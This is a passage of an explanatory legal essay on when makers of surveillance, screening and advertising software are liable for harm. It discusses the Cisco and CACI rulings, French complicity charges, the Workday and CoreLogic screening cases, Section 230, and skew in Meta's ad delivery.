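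Under the 1789 law, plaintiffs can now lose even after proving their case to a jury. In 2024 a jury found that CACI, a US military contractor, had conspired in the torture of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and awarded three of them $42 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 but reversed it in August because of *Cisco*, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts. The detainees had argued that their claim resembled piracy, one of the three kinds of claim the law still allows, but the court disagreed, so they no longer had a right to sue.

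### Criminal complicity in France

French courts have treated similar sales as possible crimes. Amesys, a French company, supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic. Two human rights organisations filed a complaint in 2011. They were joined by Libyans who said the regime had used their intercepted messages against them. Nexa, a successor firm, faced a similar complaint over a surveillance system it allegedly sold to Egypt. In 2021 investigating judges in Paris charged executives of both firms with complicity in torture and, in Nexa's case, in enforced disappearances.

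In late 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives but cancelled those against Nexa and its executives. A charge at this stage means that judges see serious or consistent evidence of involvement, not that they have found anyone guilty. Nexa and its executives became "assisted witnesses", a French status for people whom judges may still investigate but don't yet have enough evidence to charge. Eleven years after the first complaint, neither case had come to trial.

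French law is better suited to such cases than American law in two respects. Victims can join a criminal investigation as civil parties, so they don't have to find a separate right to sue. And France's highest criminal court held in 2021 that someone who helps others commit crimes against humanity can be an accomplice without sharing their purpose, as long as he knows they are committing or about to commit such crimes. That case concerned payments that the cement company Lafarge allegedly made to armed groups in Syria. Under this rule, an executive could not escape liability by proving that the company cared only about the sale. But investigators still have to obtain records from other countries, and the rule is of little help to victims who wait more than a decade for a trial.

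### Routes still open to victims

The Falun Gong plaintiffs are still pursuing their case against Cisco. They had also accused the company of assault, battery and false imprisonment, which are wrongs under state law and don't depend on a judge creating a new right to sue. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides filed briefs on 2 September 2026. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), a Transnational Litigation Blog post by an author who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, explains their argument that the 1789 law gives federal courts power over a foreigner's claim for a wrong that violates international law, and that state law can create the claim.

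Cisco replies that the plaintiffs raised this too late, that the Constitution doesn't allow federal courts to hear such claims, and that they are trying to revive what the Supreme Court rejected. The last argument is weak because the Supreme Court didn't address state law. The constitutional argument is harder to answer, though the Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that federal courts could rely on their power to hear disputes between foreigners and American citizens. If Cisco wins, the plaintiffs might try a state court. In either court, they would still have to show which country's law applies to police violence in China, and that Cisco's help was enough to make it liable.

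Some victims can still sue under other federal laws. The antiterrorism law in *Taamneh* expressly covers helpers, and the trafficking law in *Salesforce* covers anyone who takes part in a venture and profits from it. Neither was written for a company that helps a foreign police force find dissidents. If a company itself broke into someone's device, as a jury was told NSO Group did to WhatsApp's users, the victim can sue it for the break-in without having to prove aiding and abetting.

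Congress could also add the missing right to sue. *U.S. Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options* (Wang, 2026) lists new legislation among the remaining possibilities, along with state claims that have a strong enough connection to the United States. A short amendment to the 1991 law could make people who knowingly aid torture liable to its victims. It would also have to cover companies explicitly, because the present law allows claims only against individuals, and specify whether knowledge is enough for liability.

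## Software that screens job applicants and tenants

American employment and housing laws forbid both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral burdens a protected group more than others without enough justification. An applicant who sues over screening software on the second ground doesn't have to show that its maker meant to discriminate or knowingly helped anyone who did. Makers therefore argue that the software only produced a score or a list of records, and that the employer or landlord made the decision.

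### Selection rates

Suppose 600 white people and 200 Black people apply to a company, which interviews 300 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get through:

white applicants: 300 ÷ 600 = 50%

Black applicants: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

ratio of the two rates: 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

If the company had interviewed Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, it would have interviewed 100 of them, 40 more than it did. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. If both groups had the same chance of an interview, a gap this large would appear about once in a million times. With ten applicants in each group, five interviews against three would be weak evidence that their chances differed.

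The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out a test for employment discrimination claims. The plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue and show that it caused the disparity. The employer can then try to justify the practice, for example by proving that the job requires it.

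The customer's part differs from the maker's in what each caused. Suppose the customer first applies its own minimum requirement, and then a score calculated by the maker's software. Two quite different sequences of events could produce the same 300 and 60 interviews.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 200 |
| History A: met the employer's requirement | 480 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
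| History A: then passed the maker's score | 300 (62.5% of 480) | 60 (37.5% of 160) |
| History B: met the employer's requirement | 360 (60%) | 72 (36%) |
| History B: then passed the maker's score | 300 (83% of 360) | 60 (83% of 72) |

Either the maker's score or the employer's requirement could have created the whole gap. A rejected applicant can't tell which did, and neither can a court that sees only the final figures. The maker's claim that the customer decided is strong if the requirement created the gap, but weak if the score did, even if a recruiter at the company clicked "reject" every time.

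### The agent theory in Mobley v. Workday

Workday is a Californian company that sells personnel software, which its customers use to collect and process job applications. Customers can also switch on features that assess applicants. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, picks out the skills in a job posting and in an application, and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. One of the jobs required the same qualifications as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*.

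Workday replied that federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had alleged enough to meet that test. On his account, Workday's software "was not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

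Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool was doing, so nobody would be liable if the vendor wasn't. Lin also cited an older case about a company that ran employers' retirement plans and used life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments. An appeals court held the company liable as the employers' agent. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employers an automatic system that paid women less.

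She then said that a software maker is not the employer's agent if its product plays no part in working out whom to hire. Examples are a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort its workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40, and an email program that delivers the rejections.

Workday's case is harder than these. An employer can set its own "knockout" criteria, such as a professional licence, and have the software immediately reject anyone who doesn't meet them. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, points out that the rejection at 1:50 a.m. may have come from such a rule. The hour is good evidence that a machine sent the email, but it doesn't show who set the rule the machine applied.

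Mobley lost several other claims in the same ruling. He had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, and awareness of unequal results is not enough to show intent. His claim under Californian law that Workday had aided and abetted employers failed because he had not said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew. The surviving claim treats the screening as Workday's own conduct, so the Supreme Court's limits on liability for other people's wrongs, in *Cox* and *Cisco*, don't directly affect it.

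The agent theory has its own difficulty, because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it acts for, and an employer can't inspect how Workday's software arrives at a score. Chang answers that employers keep the right to switch features off, override results or end the contract. A client can likewise dismiss a lawyer without directing the lawyer's professional judgement. If Chang is right, employers' power to overrule Workday is part of what makes Workday their agent.

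### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then choose to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had objected that nobody could qualify, since it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success. Lin compared this with Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and with the company's own description of its skills scores. She thought a "low" score could count as denying a recommendation. But she excluded applicants whom the software had screened only by criteria the employer alone had chosen, because Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

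Published accounts disagree about how many applications are involved, with some giving 1.1 million and others 1.1 billion. The order has the larger figure, quoting Workday's statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the relevant period. That is a count of applications, not people, and Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had set on who could join. In July 2025 she extended the claim to two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

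In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't change the statutes, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue. Workday also argued that the age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July the company was still asking to appeal the point early, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026).

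In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin answered that an agent under that law is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Regulations that California adopted in October 2025 define an agent to include someone who carries out an employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

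The same ruling allowed a claim to proceed that the software can penalise disabled applicants through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday said that its tools make no hiring decisions, that they consider "only job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests them to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The second point doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, which is about neutral criteria with unequal effects. A gap in employment can count against a person who took a year off for cancer treatment even if the software has no record of the illness. The testing would answer the claim if it were thorough and Workday produced the results.

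Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest filings, from 10 November 2026. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It asks Lin not to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It says that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the lawsuit didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

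If Workday's description is accurate, the missing analysis is a serious weakness, because the plaintiffs would have no selection rates to compare. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### How CrimSAFE works

The housing case got as far as a ten-day trial, which the software's maker won. Carmen Arroyo lived in a one-bedroom apartment in Connecticut. Her son Mikhail had suffered a brain injury in an accident, and in April 2016 she asked to move with him into a larger apartment in the same building. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

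CrimSAFE searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The landlord chooses which records it should report by type of offence, severity and age, up to 99 years back for convictions and seven for charges. If the software finds a record that fits those settings, it sends the landlord everything in the database about that record. The report also includes a "lease decision", which CrimSAFE works out from the landlord's criteria and the applicant's credit score and criminal history.

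Every new user sees the full record by default. WinnResidential had changed that setting for staff at its buildings because its executives feared that employees who earned commission would be too eager to approve applicants. The on-site manager saw only "Record(s) Found" and a request to verify that the records applied to the applicant and to follow the company's screening policies. The leasing agent did not verify the records and told Arroyo that the company had turned her son down.

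The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo learned this from WinnResidential in December 2016, and by April 2017 the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, 14 months after the application and ten days after a state commission held a hearing on Arroyo's complaint. In its answer to the complaint, WinnResidential said it did not know the details behind such refusals because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic said the decision was WinnResidential's.

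### Why CoreLogic won

Arroyo argued that refusing people over criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants, and that CoreLogic was partly responsible. The trial judge ruled in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord decided whether to accept a tenant. The US Justice Department and the federal housing department supported Arroyo's appeal. They argued that the Act forbids anyone from making housing unavailable, so it can apply to a screening company that doesn't make the final decision.

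On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) that the Act excludes no type of defendant. Banks, estate agents and local governments can be liable even though they are not the landlord. But Arroyo still had to prove that CoreLogic caused the refusal. Supreme Court precedent requires a direct relation between the conduct and the harm, and it is not enough that the harm was foreseeable. The judges held that the refusal was too remote from CoreLogic's conduct because it followed a series of choices by WinnResidential about settings, access, messages and finally Mikhail himself.

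Arroyo replied that CrimSAFE made housing harder to get, but the judges thought many people's actions do that. She also said CoreLogic had kept the records from on-site staff, but in fact WinnResidential had switched off their access. Finally, she compared the case to one in which a senior manager dismisses a worker, relying on false complaints from a prejudiced supervisor. The employer can be liable there because the manager is a conduit for someone else's bias. The judges answered that WinnResidential was applying its own policies, using accurate information it had asked for.

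Her remaining argument was that CoreLogic could have offered landlords fewer options, for instance by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The court replied that federal law allows a company to report charges less than seven years old, and that making lawful information available doesn't break the Fair Housing Act. This reply is weak, because a practice that is lawful under one statute can still have an unjustified disparate impact under another. CoreLogic chose to let landlords search back 99 years, and some of them probably do so because the option is there. The court's better point is that WinnResidential could have chosen a shorter period and a more careful procedure, but didn't.

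Read strictly, the ruling's rule about direct harm would protect almost any maker, even one whose scores were thoroughly biased, because the landlord always acts after the software has produced its result. But the judges spent much of their opinion on how completely WinnResidential controlled CrimSAFE, and they left room for a case in which the customer is a mere conduit. A narrower reading, under which a maker can be sued if it supplies the judgement as well as the information, fits the facts better.

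### A score of the maker's own

CoreLogic's tenant-screening business was later renamed SafeRent Solutions and then sued over a different product. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. She offered references showing that she had paid her rent on time for many years. The management company told her that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

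Landlords had not written the formula behind the score. According to the plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent*, it counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and it ignored housing vouchers, through which a public agency pays much of the rent directly. If the rent is $1,500 and the voucher covers $1,100, the landlord stands to lose only $400 a month if the tenant runs out of money. A score that leaves out the voucher treats the full $1,500 as at risk. The plaintiffs said the score hurt Black and Hispanic applicants most.

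SafeRent also argued that landlords made the decisions. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in 2023, and in November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with housing vouchers unless an independent body has validated the score. The company admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not prove that the score was discriminatory. But the remedy shows that SafeRent could change how the score affected voucher holders across the country, which no single landlord could have done.

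### Applying a rule and making a judgement

The three products differ in who sets the criteria, who weighs them, and whether a person can see the reasons and overrule the result.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent score | Candidate Skills Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The landlord, from CoreLogic's menu | SafeRent | The employer writes the posting; the software extracts the skills |
| Who weighs them? | The landlord, by choosing which records count | SafeRent's formula | Workday's software |
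| Can staff see the reasons and overrule the result? | Managers could; on-site staff could not see the record | The management company said it could not | Workday says recruiters decide; the plaintiffs dispute it |
| Outcome | CoreLogic won after a trial | Settlement | No trial yet |

One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether customers could predict the result from their own instructions. A landlord who tells CrimSAFE to report felony convictions from the past ten years knows whom it will flag, but one who buys a SafeRent score does not, because the formula determines what counts as a bad tenant. Workday's skills feature is in between. An employer that asks for "customer service" sets a criterion, but the software determines whether ten years on an IT help desk satisfies it. If the software tends to miss skills under the job titles that older people have on their CVs, Workday is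 responsible for that.

The court rulings differ for other reasons too. Employment law explicitly covers agents, while the housing claim didn't depend on agency. The judges in New York also had evidence from a trial, whereas Judge Lin, ruling in 2024, had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. If a trial showed that Workday's customers had simply used their own knockout criteria, Workday would be in CoreLogic's position and ought to win.

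The maker's liability is in addition to the customer's. Lin noted that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else, and WinnResidential settled with Arroyo.

### When customers accept whatever the software produces

Many customers don't examine the results. Chang argues that the software's maker is an agent if recruiters could override its recommendations but almost never do, because the recommendations then carry as much weight as automatic rejections. The maker is not an agent if recruiters treat a recommendation as one consideration among several.

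This makes a maker's legal position depend on how diligent its customers are. Workday says it has more than 11,500 customers, and it might be an agent of the careless ones and only a supplier to the rest. It would be harsh to blame a company for carelessness it warned against, but makers often encourage that carelessness in their marketing. Chang suggests looking for marketing that promises to cut the time recruiters spend on screening by a certain percentage. A company that advertises this way can hardly claim it expected recruiters to read every application.

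A warning is easy to add. CrimSAFE's report included a message telling staff to verify the record, and the leasing agent ignored it. The appeals court counted the message in CoreLogic's favour, which was reasonable because CoreLogic also gave customers the full record by default. If a message alone were enough to avoid responsibility, every maker would add one, and rejected applicants would be no better off.

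The first question is who weighs the criteria, because it matters less whether staff review the results when the customer set the rule. If a landlord sets a 99-year search and accepts every result without looking, no human has considered the applicant, but the software is still enforcing the landlord's policy, and the landlord is also responsible for the failure to review. With a score like SafeRent's, the maker weighs the criteria, so a customer who accepts every result has in effect let the maker decide.

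Even if recruiters always agree with the software, they may be reaching the same conclusions independently rather than deferring to it. An employer could test this by hiding the scores from recruiters for a random half of the applicants. If recruiters interview 20% of low-scoring applicants when the scores are hidden but only 2% when they are visible, showing the scores eliminates nine out of ten interviews those applicants would otherwise get. If recruiters interview 2% either way, they would have rejected the same people without the software.

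Workday says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from the nearly 500 that had not. This is some evidence that the features did not change much. But most applicants to most employers get a rejection or no reply, so the similarity doesn't show whether applicants over 40 did worse than younger ones where the features were on. Comparing interview rates by age at the two sets of employers would be far more informative.

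Even careful recruiters may not fix the problem. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a discriminatory stage in a selection process is unlawful even if later stages balance the overall numbers. In history A, the company could interview 40 more Black applicants to make the two rates equal. But the software would still have given low scores to Black applicants who deserved better, and those the company didn't reconsider would still have lost their chance because of their scores.

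Some applicants are now making legal claims that don't depend on who made the decision. In January 2026 people who had applied for jobs through Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, sued it under consumer-report laws, which give people rights over the files companies compile about them. Chang thinks their lawyers avoided the agent theory because Eightfold's software only makes recommendations to recruiters. These rights would help applicants find out what a score was based on, but they can be hard to use. Arroyo spent months asking CoreLogic for her son's file. CoreLogic first demanded a power of attorney, which he was too badly injured to give, and then refused her court certificate because the copy didn't show an impressed seal. The appeals court held that CoreLogic could insist on the seal.

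## The "neutral tools" rule for websites and advertising

A website that matches people with homes or jobs has an extra defence in American courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A website therefore usually isn't liable for displaying a user's libellous comment, although a newspaper can be liable for printing a libellous letter. The immunity doesn't cover material that the service created or developed, even "in part", so courts have to decide how much a site can do with its users' material before it counts as having helped to develop it.

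Congress passed Section 230 because of a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court held Prodigy responsible for a libellous message because it had acted like a publisher by deleting other messages for bad taste. CompuServe, a rival that did not review what people posted, had escaped liability. Prodigy's users posted over 60,000 messages a day, too many to check, so its safest course would have been to check none. Section 230 removed that incentive. A site may delete whatever it finds objectionable and keep its immunity, so the law doesn't require it to be neutral. The phrase "neutral tools" comes from judges, who used it to describe what a site can offer without becoming a developer of the content.

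### The questions and the comment box

The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one. Before using the site, everyone had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then choose their preferences for a roommate on the same three points. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the company did online what a housing broker may not do in person.

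The eleven judges agreed that the company had no immunity for its questions, because it had written them and required users to answer. Eight of them also denied immunity for the profile pages that displayed the answers, and for the search and email systems that used the answers to hide listings. For example, a gay man would get no emails about rooms whose owners accepted only straight men. The company replied that users took the last step before a profile appeared. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski answered that this didn't make users solely responsible for the profile, just as a cinema projectionist isn't a film's sole producer because he pushes the last button before it is shown.

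Under Kozinski's test, a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal a painting loses it. A search engine keeps its immunity when a user searches for a "white roommate", because the discrimination comes from the user and the search engine has only supplied a neutral tool.

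Roommates.com also had a blank box for "Additional Comments", where some users wrote that they wanted only white men or were not looking for Black Muslims. The company kept its immunity for this box because it hadn't suggested such remarks, it published them as written, and it couldn't have found them without reading every comment. The most openly racist statements on the site therefore carried the least legal risk for the company. This makes sense if the law aims to hold the maker responsible for what it added, though it seems a perverse way to reduce harm.

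Judge Margaret McKeown, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that sorting and searching are basic functions of websites, and that drop-down menus are everywhere. She also accused the majority of confusing immunity with liability. Goldman (2008), in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)*, likewise thought the majority had made an unstated judgement that housing law should prevail over Section 230. The criticism has some merit, because a court can't decide whether a menu contributes to something illegal without a view of what is illegal. Kozinski accepted that a dating site could use similar menus, even for race and religion, and remain immune. The rule is therefore hard to apply in advance, but it makes companies consider what their menus are for.

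When the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that Roommates.com had broken federal and Californian housing law. The appeals court reversed that ruling too in 2012. In the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate. Com, LLC* (2012), Kozinski read "dwelling" in the Fair Housing Act as an independent living unit, so the law does not cover the choice of roommates within one. Under a broader reading, a court might have to decide whether a dwelling could be "a bottom bunk and half an armoire". Courthouse News quotes him doubting that Congress, in the 1960s, meant to make women accept men as roommates. The court also relied on the constitutional freedom to choose whom to live with, according to Willamette Law Online's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012).

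The company lost its immunity but still won the case, because the discrimination its questions had contributed to turned out to be lawful. A site that asked the same questions for landlords letting separate flats couldn't rely on the 2012 ruling. Immunity determines only whether a maker has to defend what it did, not whether it did anything wrong.

### Facebook's targeting menus

Facebook gave advertisers a far larger menu of options for choosing who could see an advertisement. In 2016 ProPublica reporters placed housing advertisements that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook banned some of these options for housing, but advertisers could get the same result with others. Under a 2019 settlement of several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode.

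Unlike Roommates.com, Facebook didn't make anyone discriminate, since advertisers could ignore the menu. Kozinski had said that a housing site could let users filter emails by their own criteria as long as it didn't require discriminatory ones. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, a Hispanic woman looking for housing in New York said she saw fewer advertisements than a white friend who ran the same search. The trial judge treated Facebook's tools as neutral and dismissed the case. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived it in an unpublished ruling, which doesn't bind later courts. The court reasoned that, on the facts alleged, Facebook was a co-developer because it had created the categories, sorted its users into them and invited advertisers to choose among them.

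The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Vargas* is better than a rule based only on compulsion. An option to exclude an ethnic group from housing advertisements has hardly any lawful use, and Facebook itself identified who belonged to the group. The same option may be harmless in an advertisement for a concert, so Facebook's fault was in offering it for housing.

### How delivery works

Removing options from the menu doesn't settle who sees an advertisement, because the advertiser's choices only determine who is eligible. Each time a user could see an advertisement, Facebook runs an auction among those competing for that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

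total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the probability, predicted by Meta's software, that a given user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click for a lumberjack vacancy, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 6 cents when the user is a man and 2 cents when the user is a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 4 cents for either, the vacancy wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. If the audience has equal numbers of men and women, a quarter of the people who would have clicked are women, and none of them sees the job. Real predictions vary from person to person, so the split is seldom this complete, but an auction can turn a moderate difference in interest into a much larger difference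 in who hears of a job.

### The experiments of 2019

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination, partly through its ad delivery system. Facebook said the department had "no evidence" about delivery. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided some evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, set the same target audience for all the advertisements in each comparison, and recorded who saw them.

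The same advertisement reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because advertisers compete harder for women. The picture had a larger effect than the budget: an advertisement about bodybuilding went mostly to men and one about cosmetics mostly to women. Swapping the pictures partway through quickly reversed the pattern.

To test whether users' reactions were responsible, the researchers made the photographs about 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads targeted the whole country, the invisible "male" pictures reached an audience of about 60% men, and the "female" ones about 45% men. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

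The researchers also advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each.

| Advertisements | Who saw them |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry jobs | Over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Janitor jobs | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier jobs (most extreme result) | 85% women |
| Taxi jobs (most extreme result) | 75% Black |
| Housing, depending on the advertisement | From 51% to over 72% Black |

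Facebook doesn't report users' race, so the researchers used lists of white voters from some areas of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred race from location. They repeated each housing test with the areas reversed, but didn't do this for the job ads. Regional differences in interest could therefore explain some of the racial gap in the job results, though not the gap between men and women. The researchers also asked Facebook to seek clicks, which advertisers don't have to do if they only want their ads to be seen. *Discrimination through optimization* therefore can't establish how skewed job advertising was in general. It does show that discrimination doesn't come only from advertisers, since these advertisers hadn't targeted anyone by race or sex.

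### Correcting the skew

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did, counting by how often each group sees advertisements:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but women get 60% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of all showings from women to men would make the split equal. The software repeatedly measures this gap and adjusts Meta's bids to close it. For advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of cases for gender and 81% for estimated race. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so here, too, making the software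 fairer means classifying people by group.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same advertisements with and without the "housing" label that activates it. In all 18 tests for race, the system reduced the variance from over 10% to under 10%. Gender was rarely far out of balance even without the system. Meta passed the cost of the correction on to its customers, whose advertisements, over all 36 tests, reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached.

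Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have less effect. When the researchers ran an ad for a hair product without a label, 60–65% of its showings went to Black users. That share fell to 43–44% when they labelled the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit offer. They tested one product with three audiences per label, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The system doesn't cover education ads, although *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), by some of the same researchers, found evidence of racial bias in how they are delivered.

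The settlement has gaps of its own. It measures balance by showings rather than by people reached, so an advertisement that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives small and large campaigns equal weight, and it lets Meta leave 19% of campaigns uncorrected for race. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% of campaigns could account for 79% of all showings. They did not find that Meta had left the largest campaigns uncorrected.

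They also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which describes Meta's system as still in use, says an employer can't easily do this because platforms bar American advertisers from targeting these advertisements by group. The ban stops a landlord from excluding Black tenants, but it also stops an employer from paying for extra showings to women the software passes over.

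### Recommendations in court

American judges still disagree about whether Section 230 protects a site's own choice of what to show people. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, members of the Rohingya, a persecuted and largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, alleged that Facebook had promoted hateful posts because they kept users on the site, and that this had incited violence against the Rohingya. The trial judge dismissed the case because it was brought too late. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, but under Section 230 instead. It held that matching users with content is publishing, even if the users didn't ask for that content, and that Meta had not materially contributed to what other people wrote.

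All three judges thought that earlier rulings, which they had to follow, had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon would limit "publisher" to traditional decisions such as whether to print, withdraw or alter something (Forster, Parker and colleagues, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, 2026), so recommending content would fall outside the immunity. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the opposite view. The problem with Berzon's reading is that every site has to put posts in some order, and a search engine that couldn't safely rank its results would be useless.

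A federal appeals court in Philadelphia has taken a narrower view of the immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* recounts that the trial judge called algorithms mere "tools" of publishing, but the appeals court disagreed in 2024. Earlier that year, in July, the Supreme Court had treated platforms' selection of posts as their own expression. If a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, it isn't information provided by somebody else. Companies that claim free-speech rights in their algorithms therefore find it harder to call the same algorithms neutral.

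In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also made the immunity less useful in practice by ruling that a company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must wait until the trial court has finished before it can appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) welcomes the decision, which came in a case about harm from social media design where EPIC had supported the plaintiffs. The EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) objects that it exposes small services to long and costly lawsuits. Kozinski made a similar point in 2008, writing that the immunity should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability.

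### Job advertisements in Europe

European equality bodies have addressed discrimination directly. The campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements in several countries and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that these results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* explains that showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch law, so Meta had to provide it without discriminating. Meta then had to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and it failed to.

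The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025 and recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job advertising non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither this decision nor the Dutch institute's is binding, so both depend on Meta's cooperation or on later lawsuits. Their allocation of the burden of proof is sensible, because outsiders can measure who saw a few test advertisements but only Meta can explain why.

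### When the maker chooses the audience

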